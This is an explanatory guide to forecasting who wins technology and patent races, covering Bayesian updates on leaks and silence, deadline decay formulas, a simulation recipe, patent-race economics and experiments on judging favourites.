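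This example uses μ = 10 and σ = 10, which match the releases above, and a measurement error of 5. It adds a third company, C, which last published ten months ago and scored 1400.

| Company | Public score | Age in months | Estimated private level | Standard deviation | Chance of being above 1530 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1480 | 0 | 1480 | 5 | almost none |
| B | 1465 | 3.5 | 1500 | 19 | 6% |
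| C | 1400 | 10 | 1500 | 32 | 17% |

B is as likely as not to have a system above the threshold already. C is last on the public table by 65 points, but it is the company most likely to be far above the threshold, and also the most likely to be far below it. The estimate for C has the widest spread because its public score is the oldest, which leaves more time for unusually fast or slow progress.

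C's estimate also depends more on the assumed pace. If the true pace is 8 points a month instead of 10, B's estimate is 7 points too high and C's is 20 too high. An old score is a weak basis for confidence in either direction, including the confidence needed to leave C out of the race.

Even A's reading may be older than it looks, because companies often finish a system some time before they publish it. A reading's age should be counted from when the system was finished.

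### Silence, leaks and delays

Forecasters can use Bayes' rule to update on new evidence about a competitor's private level. The odds that a claim is true after seeing the evidence equal the odds before, multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false.

Suppose the probability that B already has a system above 1500 is 50%, or odds of 1 to 1, and then a rumour appears that it does. If such a rumour appears 30% of the time when the claim is true and 10% of the time when it is false, the likelihood ratio is 3, so the odds become 3 to 1 and the probability 75%. The same rumour would raise a probability of 2.5% only to about 7%. A second rumour from the same source should barely change the probability.

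The absence of a rumour is also evidence, though weaker. No rumour appears 70% of the time if the claim is true and 90% if it is false, so a forecaster who has listened and heard nothing should lower the probability of the claim from 50% to 44%. If the company never leaked, the two figures would be equal and silence would not change the forecast.

Leaks sometimes include a score. Suppose someone reports that B's private system scored 1520, and such reports are typically off by 20 points. Weighting the report and the old estimate by the inverse of their variances moves B's estimate from 1500 to about 1510. An equally reliable report that A has privately reached 1500 would move A's estimate only from 1480 to about 1481, because A's public score is recent. In Glicko, too, a player with a high RD gains or loses more from the same result.

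If B's release is a month late, the system may have been a disappointment, but B has also had another month to improve it. Suppose that systems good enough to cross the threshold are a month late 20% of the time and disappointing ones 50% of the time. The likelihood ratio is 0.4, which alone would cut B's chance of crossing from 60% to 37.5%. But at the usual pace, the extra month raises B's chance of gaining 35 points from 60% to 75%, and applying the ratio to 75% gives about 54%. The delay has hardly changed B's chance of crossing at that release, although A's next release is now closer.

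When a company with regular releases is slightly overdue, a release is probably near, but a much longer silence may mean that something has changed, such as the company dropping out. *Private Information Acquisition and Preemption* (2022) models a race in which firms cannot see each other's breakthroughs or exits, so a firm may fall behind without noticing, or carry on against a rival that has already given up. Suppose the chance that B had quietly dropped out was 5% before accounting for the silence, and an active B would be silent for this long only 10% of the time. The silence raises the chance that B has dropped out to 0.05/(0.05 + 0.095), or 34%.

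Companies choose what to publish, but the analysis so far treats their silence as accidental. *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (2016) examines when firms in a two-stage race do best to delay or conceal an intermediate result. In *Endogenous Information Flows and the Clustering of Announcements* (2011), Acharya, DeMarzo and Kremer start from the fact that a firm can wait because outsiders do not know whether it has any news, so they can't hold its silence against it very strongly.

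Under some conditions, a competitor's silence can be weak evidence that it is advanced. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, models an AI laboratory that has found evidence of a dangerous capability and can publish a warning. Publishing helps others defend themselves, but a rival may take the warning as a sign of progress and speed up. Advanced laboratories lose more when that happens, so they publish less often. Suppose half of the laboratories with such evidence are advanced, and that they publish 20% of the time while the others publish 30%. A warning then lowers the chance that a laboratory is advanced from 50% to 40%, and silence raises it to 53%.

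The second effect is tiny, and in practice it would be smaller still, because most silent laboratories have no such evidence to publish. Ding's model also deals with warnings and leaves out the direct reports of performance that a race question usually depends on. It still gives forecasters a reason not to treat a quiet competitor as weak without some idea of what a strong one would have done.

### How a deadline lowers the odds

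When a question has a closing date, the probability should usually fall as time passes and nothing happens. Suppose a threshold has a 60% chance of being crossed within six months, and the chance is the same every day. If three months pass without a crossing, the chance of one in the remaining three is about 37%.

The reasoning goes through the chance of no crossing, which starts at 40%. With a constant daily chance, the same fraction of that survives in each half of the period, so each half has a survival probability of √0.40, or 0.63. With one half left, the chance of a crossing is 1 − 0.63. In general, if the chance was p at the start of a period of length T, and s of it has passed quietly, the chance is now

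1 − (1 − p)^((T − s)/T)

If the probability starts at 60% over six months, this gives 53% after one quiet month, 46% after two, 37% after three, 26% after four and 14% after five. The decline gets steeper as the date approaches. The forecasting blog post *Decay Functions* describes a rougher rule, that about a quarter of the original probability has gone after a quarter of the time. That rule would give 30% at the halfway point, which is seven points too low. It works well for unlikely events, since 6% falls to 3% by the halfway point under either method.

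In a race with constant rates, time without a winner reduces every competitor's chance by the same proportion. In the earlier six-month race between four rivals, three months without a winner lower the leader's chance from 32% to 21% and raise the chance of "none" from 24% to 49%. The leader's price should fall by that much even if all the news about it has been neutral, so a fall of that size is not a sign that it is losing ground.

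The formula can also estimate the probability for a date between two dates whose probabilities are known. *Whether Is Not When* (Fan, Sun and Zhao, 2026) uses it to interpret deadline ladders, which are sets of contracts on the same event with different closing dates (covered in a later section). If one contract implies a 30% chance of a crossing by 31 March and another implies a 60% chance by 30 June, assuming a constant daily chance between the two dates gives 42% by 30 April.

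### When the decay formula misleads

The daily chance is often far from constant. The formula that always holds is given in *Information Leakage at Population Scale* (2026), a study of deadline contracts on Polymarket:

(F(T) − F(s)) / (1 − F(s))

where F(t) is the chance, judged at the start, that the event happens by time t. The top line is the probability that was set aside for the remaining period, and the bottom line is the chance of having got this far without the event. Four races that all begin at 60% over six months can look very different after three quiet months:

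| How the 60% is spread over the six months | Chance left after three quiet months |
|---|---|
| The same chance every day | 37% |
| One release, on a known date in month five | 60% |
| 4% in each of the first five months and 40% in the last | 55% |
| Either a 50% chance every month or a 4% chance every month, and nobody knows which | 21% |

If the outcome depends on one scheduled release, a lack of news in the months before it gives no information, so the probability should not change until release day. It then jumps to 100% or, if no other release will follow in time, falls to zero. The first two weeks of the A and B race are like this.

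The third row describes events that bunch near a deadline. *Decay Functions* gives the example of negotiations over the US debt ceiling, in which each side gains by holding out until the end. The same pattern appears when contest entrants submit in the last hours, as in some of the prize contests described later.

The last row probably describes the most common situation in technology races. The threshold may be close, in which case someone should cross it quickly, or it may be much harder to reach than it looks. Both possibilities start out equally likely. After three months without a crossing, the chance that the threshold was close is only 12%. The constant-chance formula gives 37% here, but the correct figure is 21%.

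The evidence from real markets fits this picture, though the samples are small. *Empirical Evaluation of Deadline-Resolved Information Leakage on Documented Polymarket Insider Cases* (Nechepurenko, 2026) measured how long events took to happen after a market on them opened. A constant chance fitted acceptably for 18 military and geopolitical events. It failed for 16 regulatory decisions, because the group mixed scheduled announcements that came within two days with formal deliberations that took one to six months. *Information Leakage at Population Scale* pooled 57 recent markets of several kinds and again rejected a constant chance, but it fitted the largest single kind, 22 formal regulatory decisions, well enough. So a constant chance may be a reasonable assumption for one sort of event, but it often fails when a forecaster doesn't know which sort an event is.

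Both studies used only markets in which the event happened before the deadline, so they show how quickly those events happened but not how often events missed the deadline.

A forecaster also has to be able to tell whether a competitor has crossed the threshold. Nechepurenko follows a Polymarket contract on whether US forces would enter Iran by 30 April 2026. It opened at 25 cents on 18 March. A special operations mission around 3 April seems to have settled the contract, but traders doubted that the mission counted. The price fell to 1.5 cents on 5 April and to about 0.1 cents on 9 April, the day the contract paid out as "Yes". The decay formula, starting from 25%, would still have given about 14% on 8 April. The rest of the fall came from traders misreading the rules. Race questions have the same problem when it is unclear whether a preview version or a private test counts as crossing the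 threshold.

Rivals also react to each other, which a fixed schedule doesn't allow for. Ding cites OpenAI's account of starting a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. If news like that raised all the rates in the four-rival race by half with three months left, the chance of a finish would rise from 51% to 66%. Ding notes that news of a lead can also discourage a rival if the lead looks impossible to catch. In the model of Acharya and colleagues, bad news about the market can trigger immediate announcements while good news slows them, so firms' announcement dates aren't independent either.

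### When to estimate "none" first

Forecasters who give each competitor in turn a chance of being first tend to reach 100% with nothing left for the "none" outcome. It's often better to first estimate the chance that anyone crosses the threshold in time, then divide that chance among the competitors. Fan and colleagues similarly split their ladders into the probability that the event happens by the last date and its timing if it does happen.

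This order matters most when the main doubt is about the threshold itself. Suppose each of four rivals has a 30% chance of crossing in time. If their chances are independent, the probability that none does is 0.7^4, or 24%. Now suppose there is a 50% chance that the threshold is out of reach for everyone this year, and that otherwise each rival has an independent 60% chance. Each rival's overall chance is still 30%, so looking at the rivals one by one would not reveal any difference, but the probability that none crosses rises to 51%. Splitting the remaining probability evenly gives each rival a 12% chance of being first, compared with 19% in the first case.

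Estimating the probability of "none" first is also sensible when the field is large and poorly known, or when few releases are due before the closing date. The estimate can draw on how long competitors took to reach earlier thresholds of similar difficulty, and on how the remaining gap compares with the gain from a typical release. When two or three dated releases will decide the race, as with A and B, a separate estimate is unnecessary because the table of releases already gives the probability of "none".

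### A simulation recipe

Formulas become awkward when releases, hidden progress and shared difficulty all matter. A simulation handles them with simple arithmetic, and a spreadsheet is enough for a small race.

1. Write down the threshold, the closing date, the tie rule, and how long a new release takes to appear on the scoreboard. A release three days before the closing date may not get a score in time.
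2. For each competitor, list the last public score, its age, the past intervals between releases and the past gains. Add an "unknown entrant" if the question allows one to win.
3. Begin a run by drawing whatever affects everyone, such as whether progress is fast or slow this year and whether the threshold is reachable at all. Every competitor in that run gets the same draw.
4. Draw each competitor's private level today from its old score, its pace and the spread for its age. Adjust for leaks and delays with Bayes' rule, and give long-silent competitors a chance of having dropped out.
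5. Draw each competitor's future release dates from its past intervals. Discard any draw in which the next release would already have happened, since it hasn't.
6. Move each private level forward to each release date, add measurement error, and check whether the published score reaches the threshold.
7. Record the first competitor to cross by the closing date, or "none" if nobody does.
8. Repeat at least 10,000 times. Each competitor's share of the runs is its probability, with a sampling error of about half a percentage point or less.
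9. Change the most doubtful inputs one at a time, usually the release dates and the shared difficulty, and see how far the answer moves. That movement is nearly always much larger than the sampling error.
10. As time passes, rerun with the new date and keep only the runs that agree with everything seen so far. This takes the place of the decay formula.

The A and B race can be used to test the code. In this test, the release dates and six-month limit stay the same, but the average gain per release is either 20 or 60 points, with equal probability and the same value for both companies. The standard deviation of each gain stays at 20, and there is no measurement error. The simulation should give B about 65%, A about 25% and "none" about 10%, compared with 65%, 34% and 1% when the average gain was known to be 40. Uncertainty about the shared pace lowers A's probability and barely changes B's,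 because A gets a chance to win mostly in the runs where progress is slow.

We can check step 10 on the same race. Suppose B releases on schedule and misses 1500. Before that release, A had a 74% chance of reaching 1500 at month four, whether or not a competitor had already reached it. B's miss makes it 88% likely that the pace is slow, and A's chance of reaching 1500 at its next release drops to 56%. But since B can't reach 1500 until its own next release, A's chance of being first has more than doubled.

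## The economic theory of patent races

So far, the forecaster has estimated each competitor's hazard rate directly. Economists who study patent races try to explain what determines that rate. They assume that each firm decides how much to spend on research, knowing that its rivals are making the same decision, and look for an equilibrium, a set of plans in which no firm could do better by changing only its own. The models differ on whether the leading firm is likely to stay ahead, mostly because they use different assumptions about what past work is worth and what rivals can see. The numbers in the worked examples are again invented.

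### Races in which nobody can be ahead

The early models, by Loury (1979) in *Market Structure and Innovation* and soon after by Lee and Wilde and by Reinganum, add one feature to the exponential race: each firm's research spending determines its hazard rate. Past spending does not affect a firm's current chance of success, so one firm can be ahead of another only in the sense that it is spending more.

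In these models, more entrants usually bring the first success sooner, both because more firms are trying and because each firm invests more heavily. Suppose a patent is worth $100 million, firms discount the future at 1% a month, and a hazard rate of h a month costs $400 million × h² a month, so that 10% costs $4 million. A lone firm has little reason to hurry, since nobody else can take the patent, so it chooses a rate of 4.1% and takes 24 months on average. Two firms choose 8.6% each, and the first success comes after 5.8 months on average. With four firms, each chooses 10.8%, and the average falls to 2.3 months.

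The increase in each firm's effort depends on how firms pay for research. The example follows Lee and Wilde, where firms pay as they go. In Loury's version, they commit a lump sum at the start, and each spends less as more firms compete, although the first success still tends to come sooner. Each firm's effort can also fall as the number of rivals grows if imitators share the reward.

In these models, a long history does not raise a competitor's chance of winning, and a newcomer may raise everyone's rate as well as taking a share of the wins. In the earlier race between four rivals, a newcomer with a rate of 0.06 a month lowers the leader's chance of being first within six months from 32% to 28%. If the new competition also raises all five firms' rates by 25%, the leader's chance is 30%, and the chance that no firm finishes in that time is 11%, down from 24% before the newcomer entered.

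Outsiders can often check competitors' inputs because, as Hopenhayn and Squintani (2011) note in *Preemption Games with Private Information*, research budgets, laboratories and teams are usually public even when results are secret. It is harder to check the memoryless model's assumption that past work does not raise the current chance of success. If older efforts have won similar races more often than their budgets would predict, a forecaster should not use that model.

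### Whether the incumbent wins

An incumbent is a firm that already sells the product the new invention would improve or replace, and it may not be the leader in the race. Gilbert's *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter* (2006) defines a firm's incentive to innovate as the difference between its profit if it invests and its profit if it doesn't. The dispute over incumbents is about how to measure that difference.

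Suppose an incumbent earns $100 million a year. If it patents a new version, it will earn $120 million. If a challenger patents it first, the two will compete, and the incumbent will earn $40 million and the challenger $50 million. Losing the race costs the incumbent $80 million a year compared with winning it, while the challenger gains only $50 million a year by winning.

In 1982 Gilbert and Newbery treated such a race as a kind of auction, in which the firm that commits the most money is certain to get the patent. The incumbent will pay up to $80 million a year and the challenger at most $50 million, so the incumbent patents first. It can do so even if it is worse at research.

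Reinganum replied in 1983 with a model in which success is random. The challenger may fail for years, while the incumbent keeps its $100 million. If the incumbent succeeds quickly, the new income replaces the old, so part of its prize is money it already had. Economists call this the replacement effect, which goes back to a 1962 paper by Arrow.

The replacement effect is clearest when the invention is "drastic", meaning so much better that the old product can no longer compete. Suppose the winner earns $200 million a year and the loser nothing. The two firms would then bid the same amount in the auction. For the random race, suppose also that firms discount at 5% a year and that a hazard rate of h a year costs $5 billion × h² a year. The challenger then chooses a slightly higher rate than the incumbent and wins 51% of the time, and the race lasts a little under two years on average. If research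 costs ten times as much, the race lasts about 17 years on average and the challenger wins 57% of the time, because the incumbent has many more years of existing profits to lose by ending the race early.

The result differs for the first invention, which leaves room for both firms. With the original research costs, the incumbent wins 52% of the time, whereas in the auction, with the same profits, it always wins. *Competition and Sequential Research and Development* (2025) notes that Reinganum found the motive to pre-empt to be strongest for inventions that aren't drastic. Gilbert and Newbery's result depends mainly on the assumption that spending guarantees success.

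Salant (1982), in his *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, objected that they had assumed nobody could sell a patent. If firms can trade patents, a challenger that is better at research always wins the race, since it can sell the patent to the incumbent afterwards. The firm that crosses the threshold first may therefore not be the one that owns the invention a year later.

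Etro's *Innovation by Leaders* restored the incumbent's advantage in markets that anyone can enter, provided the incumbent can commit to its research spending in advance. Outsiders keep entering until another entrant would only break even, so when the incumbent spends more, fewer outsiders enter and its old profits end at about the same date. Because spending less wouldn't delay that date, the incumbent has more reason to invest than any outsider.

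A forecaster should adjust an incumbent's hazard rate only modestly on these grounds. In the examples, the incumbent's rate was 9% above the challenger's for the invention that left room for both, and 5% and 26% below the challenger's for the drastic one. The two most important facts are how much the incumbent earns from the product at risk and whether the new product would replace it entirely. Outsiders can observe both, and company accounts often show the earnings. The forecaster has to judge whether spending reliably leads to success. Building a larger version of a working machine resembles the auction, while looking for a drug that may not exist resembles the random race.

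### When past work counts

In the models that follow, a firm can be ahead because its earlier work makes success more likely now or leaves it fewer steps to complete. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues (1983) showed in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* that even a tiny lead can end such a race.

Suppose a patent is worth $15 million, research costs $1 million a month, and a firm's monthly hazard rate rises by one percentage point with each month of work. A lone firm expects to spend $12.5 million and make a profit. Two firms that start together and never quit would each expect to spend $8.9 million for a 50% chance at $15 million, so they would lose money on average.

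If one firm had a month's head start and both stayed to the end, the follower would still win 46% of the time. But after about nine more days, the leader has enough experience to expect a profit even if the follower never quits, so no threat can drive it out. The follower would need almost two months to reach the same position. It would lose money by staying against a leader that will certainly stay, so it has to quit. Both firms can work this out in advance, so the follower quits at once.

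The result requires that the market can't support two firms working to the end, and that the follower can never become the favourite. Fudenberg and colleagues relaxed the second condition in two ways. In one model, firms must make a preliminary invention before they can work on the final product. A follower that gets lucky in this first stage takes the lead, and the former leader may quit. Followers therefore have a reason to stay in the race during the first stage, but much less once a rival has completed it.

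The other model has an information lag. In each period a firm can take one step, or two steps at more than double the cost, without seeing what its rival is doing. Followers two or more steps behind drop out, and tied firms work at full speed. A firm one step behind may try to catch up. Suppose the prize is worth 20, a single step costs 1 and a double step costs 3. If the leader has one step left and the follower has two, then in equilibrium the follower gives up 80% of the time and otherwise tries to catch up. The leader guards against this by taking the double step 70% of the time, and the follower wins only 3% of the time.

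A shorter information lag makes smaller leads decisive. If firms could see each other's work immediately, any lead would be decisive. A larger prize has the opposite effect, because it gives a follower one step behind more reason to try to catch up, though it doesn't do so for a follower two steps behind.

Harris and Vickers studied races in which followers do not always quit. In *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (1985), they modeled a race without randomness and found that the winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival. In *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987), they made progress random and found that the leader works harder than the follower, and that both work harder as the gap narrows.

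A simple model shows how much the difference in effort adds to a lead. Suppose a firm wins by getting three steps ahead, each firm chooses its hazard rate for the next step, and the cost rises with the square of that rate. A firm one step ahead chooses twice its rival's hazard rate, and a firm two steps ahead chooses four times its rival's rate, because the follower has so little chance of winning.

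| Lead | Leader's chance if both work equally hard | Leader's chance in equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| One step | 67% | 81% |
| Two steps | 83% | 96% |

Effort also falls as the gap grows. With a two-step gap, the firms' combined effort is less than a third of what it is when they are tied. In Kassab and Xie's (2025) laboratory race, reported in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, average effort was also highest between tied players. Harris and Vickers's main model counts only the gap between the firms. In a race to a threshold, each firm's distance from the threshold also matters, and Harris and Vickers found the same pattern in such races only under certain conditions.

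Doraszelski reached nearly the opposite conclusion in 2003 with a model in which a firm's hazard rate depends on both its current research and the knowledge accumulated from its past research. A leader with a large stock of knowledge may succeed even if it does little new work, so it gains less from speeding up. The follower lacks this advantage, and under many conditions it works harder than the leader. *Competition Innovation and the Effect of Knowledge Accumulation* (2023) uses a similar setting and cites several empirical studies in which lagging firms tried to catch up.

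Suppose past knowledge gives the leader a hazard rate of 8% a month and the follower 4%, and each adds four percentage points through current work. The leader then has a rate of 12% against the follower's 8% and wins 60% of the time. If the leader works less and adds only two points, while the follower works harder and adds six, both have a rate of 10% and are equally likely to win.

These models imply opposite changes in a follower's hazard rate, so the forecaster has to decide which one fits the race. A follower's giving up is plausible when second place pays nothing, rivals can see each other's progress, and no single breakthrough could reverse the order. Catching up is more plausible when the leader can reduce its effort and rely on what it already knows. Outsiders can usually tell whether second place pays, and can check whether firms that recently fell behind cut or enlarged their teams.

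A leader may slow down once its followers give up. In the information-lag model, a leader with no rivals left drops to the cheaper single step. If the other three firms quit the earlier four-firm race and the leader's rate falls from 0.10 to 0.07, only the leader can win. But its chance of finishing within six months is 34%, barely above the 32% chance it had of finishing first in that time against all three rivals. The chance that no firm finishes within six months rises from 24% to 66%.

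### When rivals hide their progress

In most of these races, firms know how far along their rivals are. When they don't, each firm has to judge what it means that a rival has not announced anything, and so does a forecaster.

Hopenhayn and Squintani modelled two firms that improve their inventions in secret. Improvements arrive at random, and the first firm to file a patent ends the race. A firm that waits may get a more valuable patent but risks being beaten. In equilibrium, each firm files once its invention is good enough, and the quality required falls over time.

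Here, the longer a rival goes without filing a patent, the more likely it is to file soon. Suppose a rival makes improvements at a rate of 25% a month and will file when it has two. After two months without a filing, there is a 33% chance that it already has one, so its chance of filing is about 8% a month. After a year, the figures are 75% and 19%. In the full model, the rival also becomes willing to file with less, which raises the rate further towards 25%. The result depends on no firm dropping out quietly. Hopenhayn and Squintani assume that a firm with anything worth patenting would patent it before dropping out.

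They also found that secret races last longer than public ones. When both firms can see each other's progress, each fears being beaten and files for a smaller invention. Forecasters should therefore expect the first filing to come later, and to be a bigger advance, in fields where results stay secret than in fields where they leak.

*Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races* (Kim and Poggi, 2025) models two firms that want to develop the same product. Each can use an existing method or first look for a faster one, and neither can see whether the other has found it. Suppose a firm finds the faster method at a rate of 5% a month and then finishes the product at a rate of 20% a month, compared with 3% using the existing method.

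| Months without a winner | Chance that the rival has the faster method | The same chance, ignoring that nobody has won |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 17% | 26% |
| 12 | 22% | 45% |
| 24 | 24% | 70% |

As the race continues, the rival has more time to find the faster method, which raises the chance that it has it. But a rival with the faster method would probably have won by now, so the fact that the race is still open lowers that chance. The two effects balance at 5/20, or 25%, and the chance never rises above that. If the method were easier to find than to use, the chance would approach 100%. After two years, a forecaster who ignored the fact that the race was still open would put the rival's hazard rate at 14% a month, when it is about 5%.

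If firms normally patent a faster method as soon as they find it, a rival that has patented nothing probably doesn't have it. But Kim and Poggi show when firms prefer to keep the method secret. A patent lets the owner sell a licence, but the rival then knows to stop searching and rush to finish with the old method. If the owner keeps the method secret, the rival may waste months looking for it.

Firms hide the method when the prize is large and the law gives strong "prior-use" protection, which lets a firm keep using a method it found independently even if someone else patents it. With the rates above, firms always patent promptly if a prior-use defence succeeds less than 59% of the time. If it always succeeds, they patent promptly only when the prize is less than about 3.8 times the expected cost of developing the product with the old method. In the two-stage race of *Dynamic R&D Competition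 under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure*, no firm discloses an intermediate success after a certain date, so a lack of announcements late in the race is very weak evidence about firms' progress.

A rival may also have stopped without anyone noticing. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) starts from remarks at the World Economic Forum in January 2026, where the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic said they would favour a pause in AI development if their competitors paused too. In the paper's model, two firms advance a technology at the same speed until they choose to stop permanently, and continuing raises the risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits. Each firm learns that the other has stopped only after a random delay.

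If news that a rival has stopped takes very long to arrive, both firms may race forever, because stopping first wouldn't prompt the other to stop in time. If the delay is short, both eventually stop, but each would like the other to stop first. Because of the delay, a firm that hasn't heard that its rival has stopped can't be sure the rival is still racing. Suppose a rival stops at a rate of 5% a month and the news takes three months on average to arrive. After a year of silence, the chance that the rival has already stopped is 15%.

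Fudenberg and Koh's model also changes how a forecaster should respond when a competitor drops out. In an ordinary patent race, the remaining firm's chance of winning goes up. When firms fear a shared disaster, the remaining firm may respond by stopping too, so most of the probability given to the firm that quit should go to "none". Moscarini and Squintani's *Competitive experimentation with private information* (2010) gives a different reason for caution. Each firm in their race has private information about how hard the invention is, and sees only whether its rival is still in. A rival that stays is therefore a good sign, and one that quits probably had bad news. If a forecaster thought the threshold had a 50% chance of being reachable, and firms quit 20% of the time when it is reachable and 50% when it isn't, one exit lowers that chance to 29%.

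A forecaster can choose among these readings of silence by looking at how the same firms behaved in earlier races. Silence is a sign of weakness in a firm that usually patents or publishes promptly, but it is nearly uninformative in one that announces only finished products. The forecaster can also often estimate the size of the prize relative to research costs. Prior-use protection is harder to judge, but Kim and Poggi expect prior use to be easier to prove in manufacturing and hardware, where firms have prototypes and production records, than in software or biotechnology.

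## Experiments on racing and on judging a favourite

The economic models differ on whether a competitor that falls behind gives up or tries harder. Company records rarely settle this, because outsiders seldom know how much effort went into a project or what its managers knew about their rivals. In a laboratory race, the experimenter sets the prize, the costs and the starting positions, and sees every decision. Other experiments study how people watching a race judge who will win.

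### Whether followers give up

Zizzo (2002) ran an experiment to test the model of races with random progress in Harris and Vickers's *Racing with uncertainty*. Contrary to the model, leaders invested no more than followers who were moderately behind, and a wider gap didn't leave the leader almost alone in the race. Tied players did invest more near the finish, as the model predicts, but this may be only because players generally invested more the further they had come. Zizzo concluded that the theory had only limited support.

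In the earlier example, a leader one step ahead wins 67% of the time if both firms work equally hard, and 81% if they behave as the model predicts. If small gaps affect effort in real races as they did in Zizzo's experiment, 67% is the better estimate.

Breitmoser, Tan and Zizzo (2010), in *Understanding perpetual R&D races*, studied races with several prizes and no fixed end. In theory, small changes to the game determine whether firms compete at all, and whether they keep competing or one becomes a permanent leader while total research falls. The players responded much less to these changes than the theory predicts, and in most versions of the game, play drifted towards a permanent leader.

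Breitmoser and his colleagues explained this with quantal response, the idea that people choose better options more often than worse ones but don't always choose the best. In the usual version, the odds of choosing one option over another are e^(λd), where d is the difference in expected payoff and λ measures how precisely people choose. Suppose λ is 1 and a small rise in costs changes the advantage of investing from +0.2 to −0.2. Perfect players would switch from always investing to never investing, while quantal-response players would go from investing 55% of the time to 45%. A forecaster using an equilibrium model should therefore expect a gradual change where the model predicts a sudden one, such as a follower quitting the moment it falls behind.

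*A Test of Perpetual R&D Races* (2006), an earlier version of the work, found that investment was highest when rivals were close. It attributed this mostly to quantal response and very little to a concern with rivalry itself.

### A race that mostly followed the theory

Kassab and Xie's results fit their theory much better. Their 94 participants in Montreal played 470 two-person races for money. The first player to collect 16 points won 20 units of laboratory currency. In each round, players could buy no points, one point for 0.2 units or two points for 0.8. If both bought points, each got an extra one. Some races began level, and others began with one player two or four points ahead. Both players could always see each other's positions.

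The theory is a version of the information-lag model, so a follower two or more points behind should quit. Players who started ahead won about 95% of the time, but followers still bought points. Across all rounds, they bought an average of 0.84 points in long races, which began near zero, and 0.96 in short races, which began when each player had at least eight points. Leaders bought about 1.5. These averages include rounds with one-point gaps, where followers may keep trying under the theory.

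Followers behaved more as the theory predicts once they had experience. In long races, followers new to the game bought 1.10 points a round, while those who had already played five short races bought 0.59. Companies that have raced each other for years may therefore give up more readily than newcomers to an industry, though the experiment is only indirect evidence for this.

Two features of the game make the 95% a poor guide to technology races. Players always received the points they paid for, so a leader who kept pace could not lose through bad luck, whereas progress in Zizzo's experiment was random. The extra point meant that a follower who kept investing helped the leader finish.

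Only five of the 470 races ended with no winner. But the races had no closing date, and the experimenters stopped one only if both players bought nothing for three rounds in a row, so this is weak evidence of how often "none" will be the right answer to a race question.

Kassab and Xie's review of other experiments gives some idea of when followers do reduce their effort. Aghion and colleagues (2018) found that stronger competition in the product market led level firms to invest more and firms that were behind to invest less. Silipo (2005) let players cooperate on research. Players who started level were more likely to cooperate than those who started apart, but they tended to stop as the finish approached. A forecaster who treats two cooperating rivals as one competitor for the whole race may therefore be wrong.

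The evidence supports modestly lowering a follower's hazard rate when the gap is large, visible and hard to close by luck, but gives little reason to lower it when the gap is small. None of these experiments put a leader against a large field whose progress was hidden.

### One strong rival or many weak ones

A forecaster who has reasonable hazard rates can still misjudge a favourite. In *The Alternative-Outcomes Effect*, Windschitl and Wells (1998) asked undergraduates to imagine a raffle in which they held 21 of 88 tickets, a 24% chance of winning. In one version, the other five players held between 12 and 15 tickets each. In the other, one of them held 52. People felt more likely to win when the other tickets were spread out. On a scale of words from "impossible" (0) to "certain" (10), their average answer was 6.1 in that version and 5.3 in the other.

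They call this the alternative-outcomes effect. They think people making a quick judgement compare the outcome they were asked about with its strongest rival, when they should compare it with all its rivals combined. They asked 157 people which other player's ticket count they would most like to know, and 86% of those with a preference chose the player with the most tickets.

The 6.1 is also too high on its own, because 5, the middle of the scale, means "as likely as unlikely". People with a 24% chance were therefore describing themselves as slightly likely to win. The favourite in a race question with many competitors often has a chance of about this size, and commentators may well describe it as the probable winner.

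In another study, Randy cleans 30 of a university's 50 classrooms each week. People were more confident that he had cleaned a particular room when four colleagues shared the other 20 than when one colleague cleaned all 20, with averages of 13.9 and 11.9 on a 21-point scale of words. Randy was the favourite in both versions, so the effect doesn't depend on the front-runner dropping to second place.

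The effect also influenced some decisions. When 80 participants chose between two raffles for $20, each with 25 slots, 65% avoided the one in which a single person held seven slots. In a hurricane study, people were more concerned about their town when the remaining risk was spread along the coast than when most of it was in one other area, but they were no more inclined to leave.

People who answered in percentages showed no significant effect in the raffle, the classroom study or a third study about cookies. That is encouraging for forecasters, who mostly give numbers, but the evidence is limited. The numerical answers shifted in the same direction in all three studies, and the difference between the effects on verbal and numerical answers was statistically significant only in the cookie study.

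In *Likelihood judgment based on previously observed outcomes*, Windschitl, Young and Jenson let participants see how often each outcome occurred instead of telling them the odds. The way occurrences were spread across the other outcomes then changed participants' numerical probabilities as well as their intuitive confidence. This is closer to the position of a forecaster, who has a list of past releases and no ticket counts.

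Windschitl and Young (2001), in *The influence of alternative outcomes on gut-level perceptions of certainty*, replicated the original finding in three more experiments with hypothetical raffles. Windschitl worked on all of these studies, but the 2001 paper also cites similar results from other researchers.

### Hopeless rivals

Adding competitors who have almost no chance can make the front-runner seem more likely to win, although logically it can only lower the front-runner's chance or leave it unchanged. Windschitl and Chambers (2004), in *The Dud-Alternative Effect in Likelihood Judgment*, asked 44 students how likely it was that a given option had come top in a survey, such as pizza in a survey of children's favourite dinners. Some students saw only pizza and hamburger, while others also saw eggplant parmesan and grilled fish. Across ten such questions, the average rating was 8.55 out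 of 11 without the unlikely options and 9.37 with them.

A second experiment replaced the ratings with imaginary bets of up to $5. The average bet rose from $3.36 to $3.77 when the hopeless options were present. Percentages barely changed, from 67.3% to 68.6%. A new set of questions given to 163 more students produced much the same pattern.

The bets matter for prediction markets because market prices come from people deciding how much to stake. A market that lists a dozen companies, eight of them with no realistic chance, may make its favourite look like a better bet than a market that lists only the other four. However, nobody in the experiment could lose money, and a trader in a real market can profit by correcting the price.

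### Naming the rivals one by one

Support theory covers a different effect, which arises when people have to think of the possibilities themselves. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, proposed that people judge descriptions of events, and that a more detailed description seems more likely. If s(A) is the strength of the evidence that a person sees for A, and s(B) the strength for the alternative, the judged probability of A is

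s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

When people judge the probability of A against B, and B is a vague category such as "someone else", they tend to see less evidence for B than for its members added together. Naming the members, or "unpacking" the category, therefore raises B's judged probability and lowers A's. On this account, judged probabilities for two outcomes should still add up to 100%, but those for three or more, judged separately, should add up to more.

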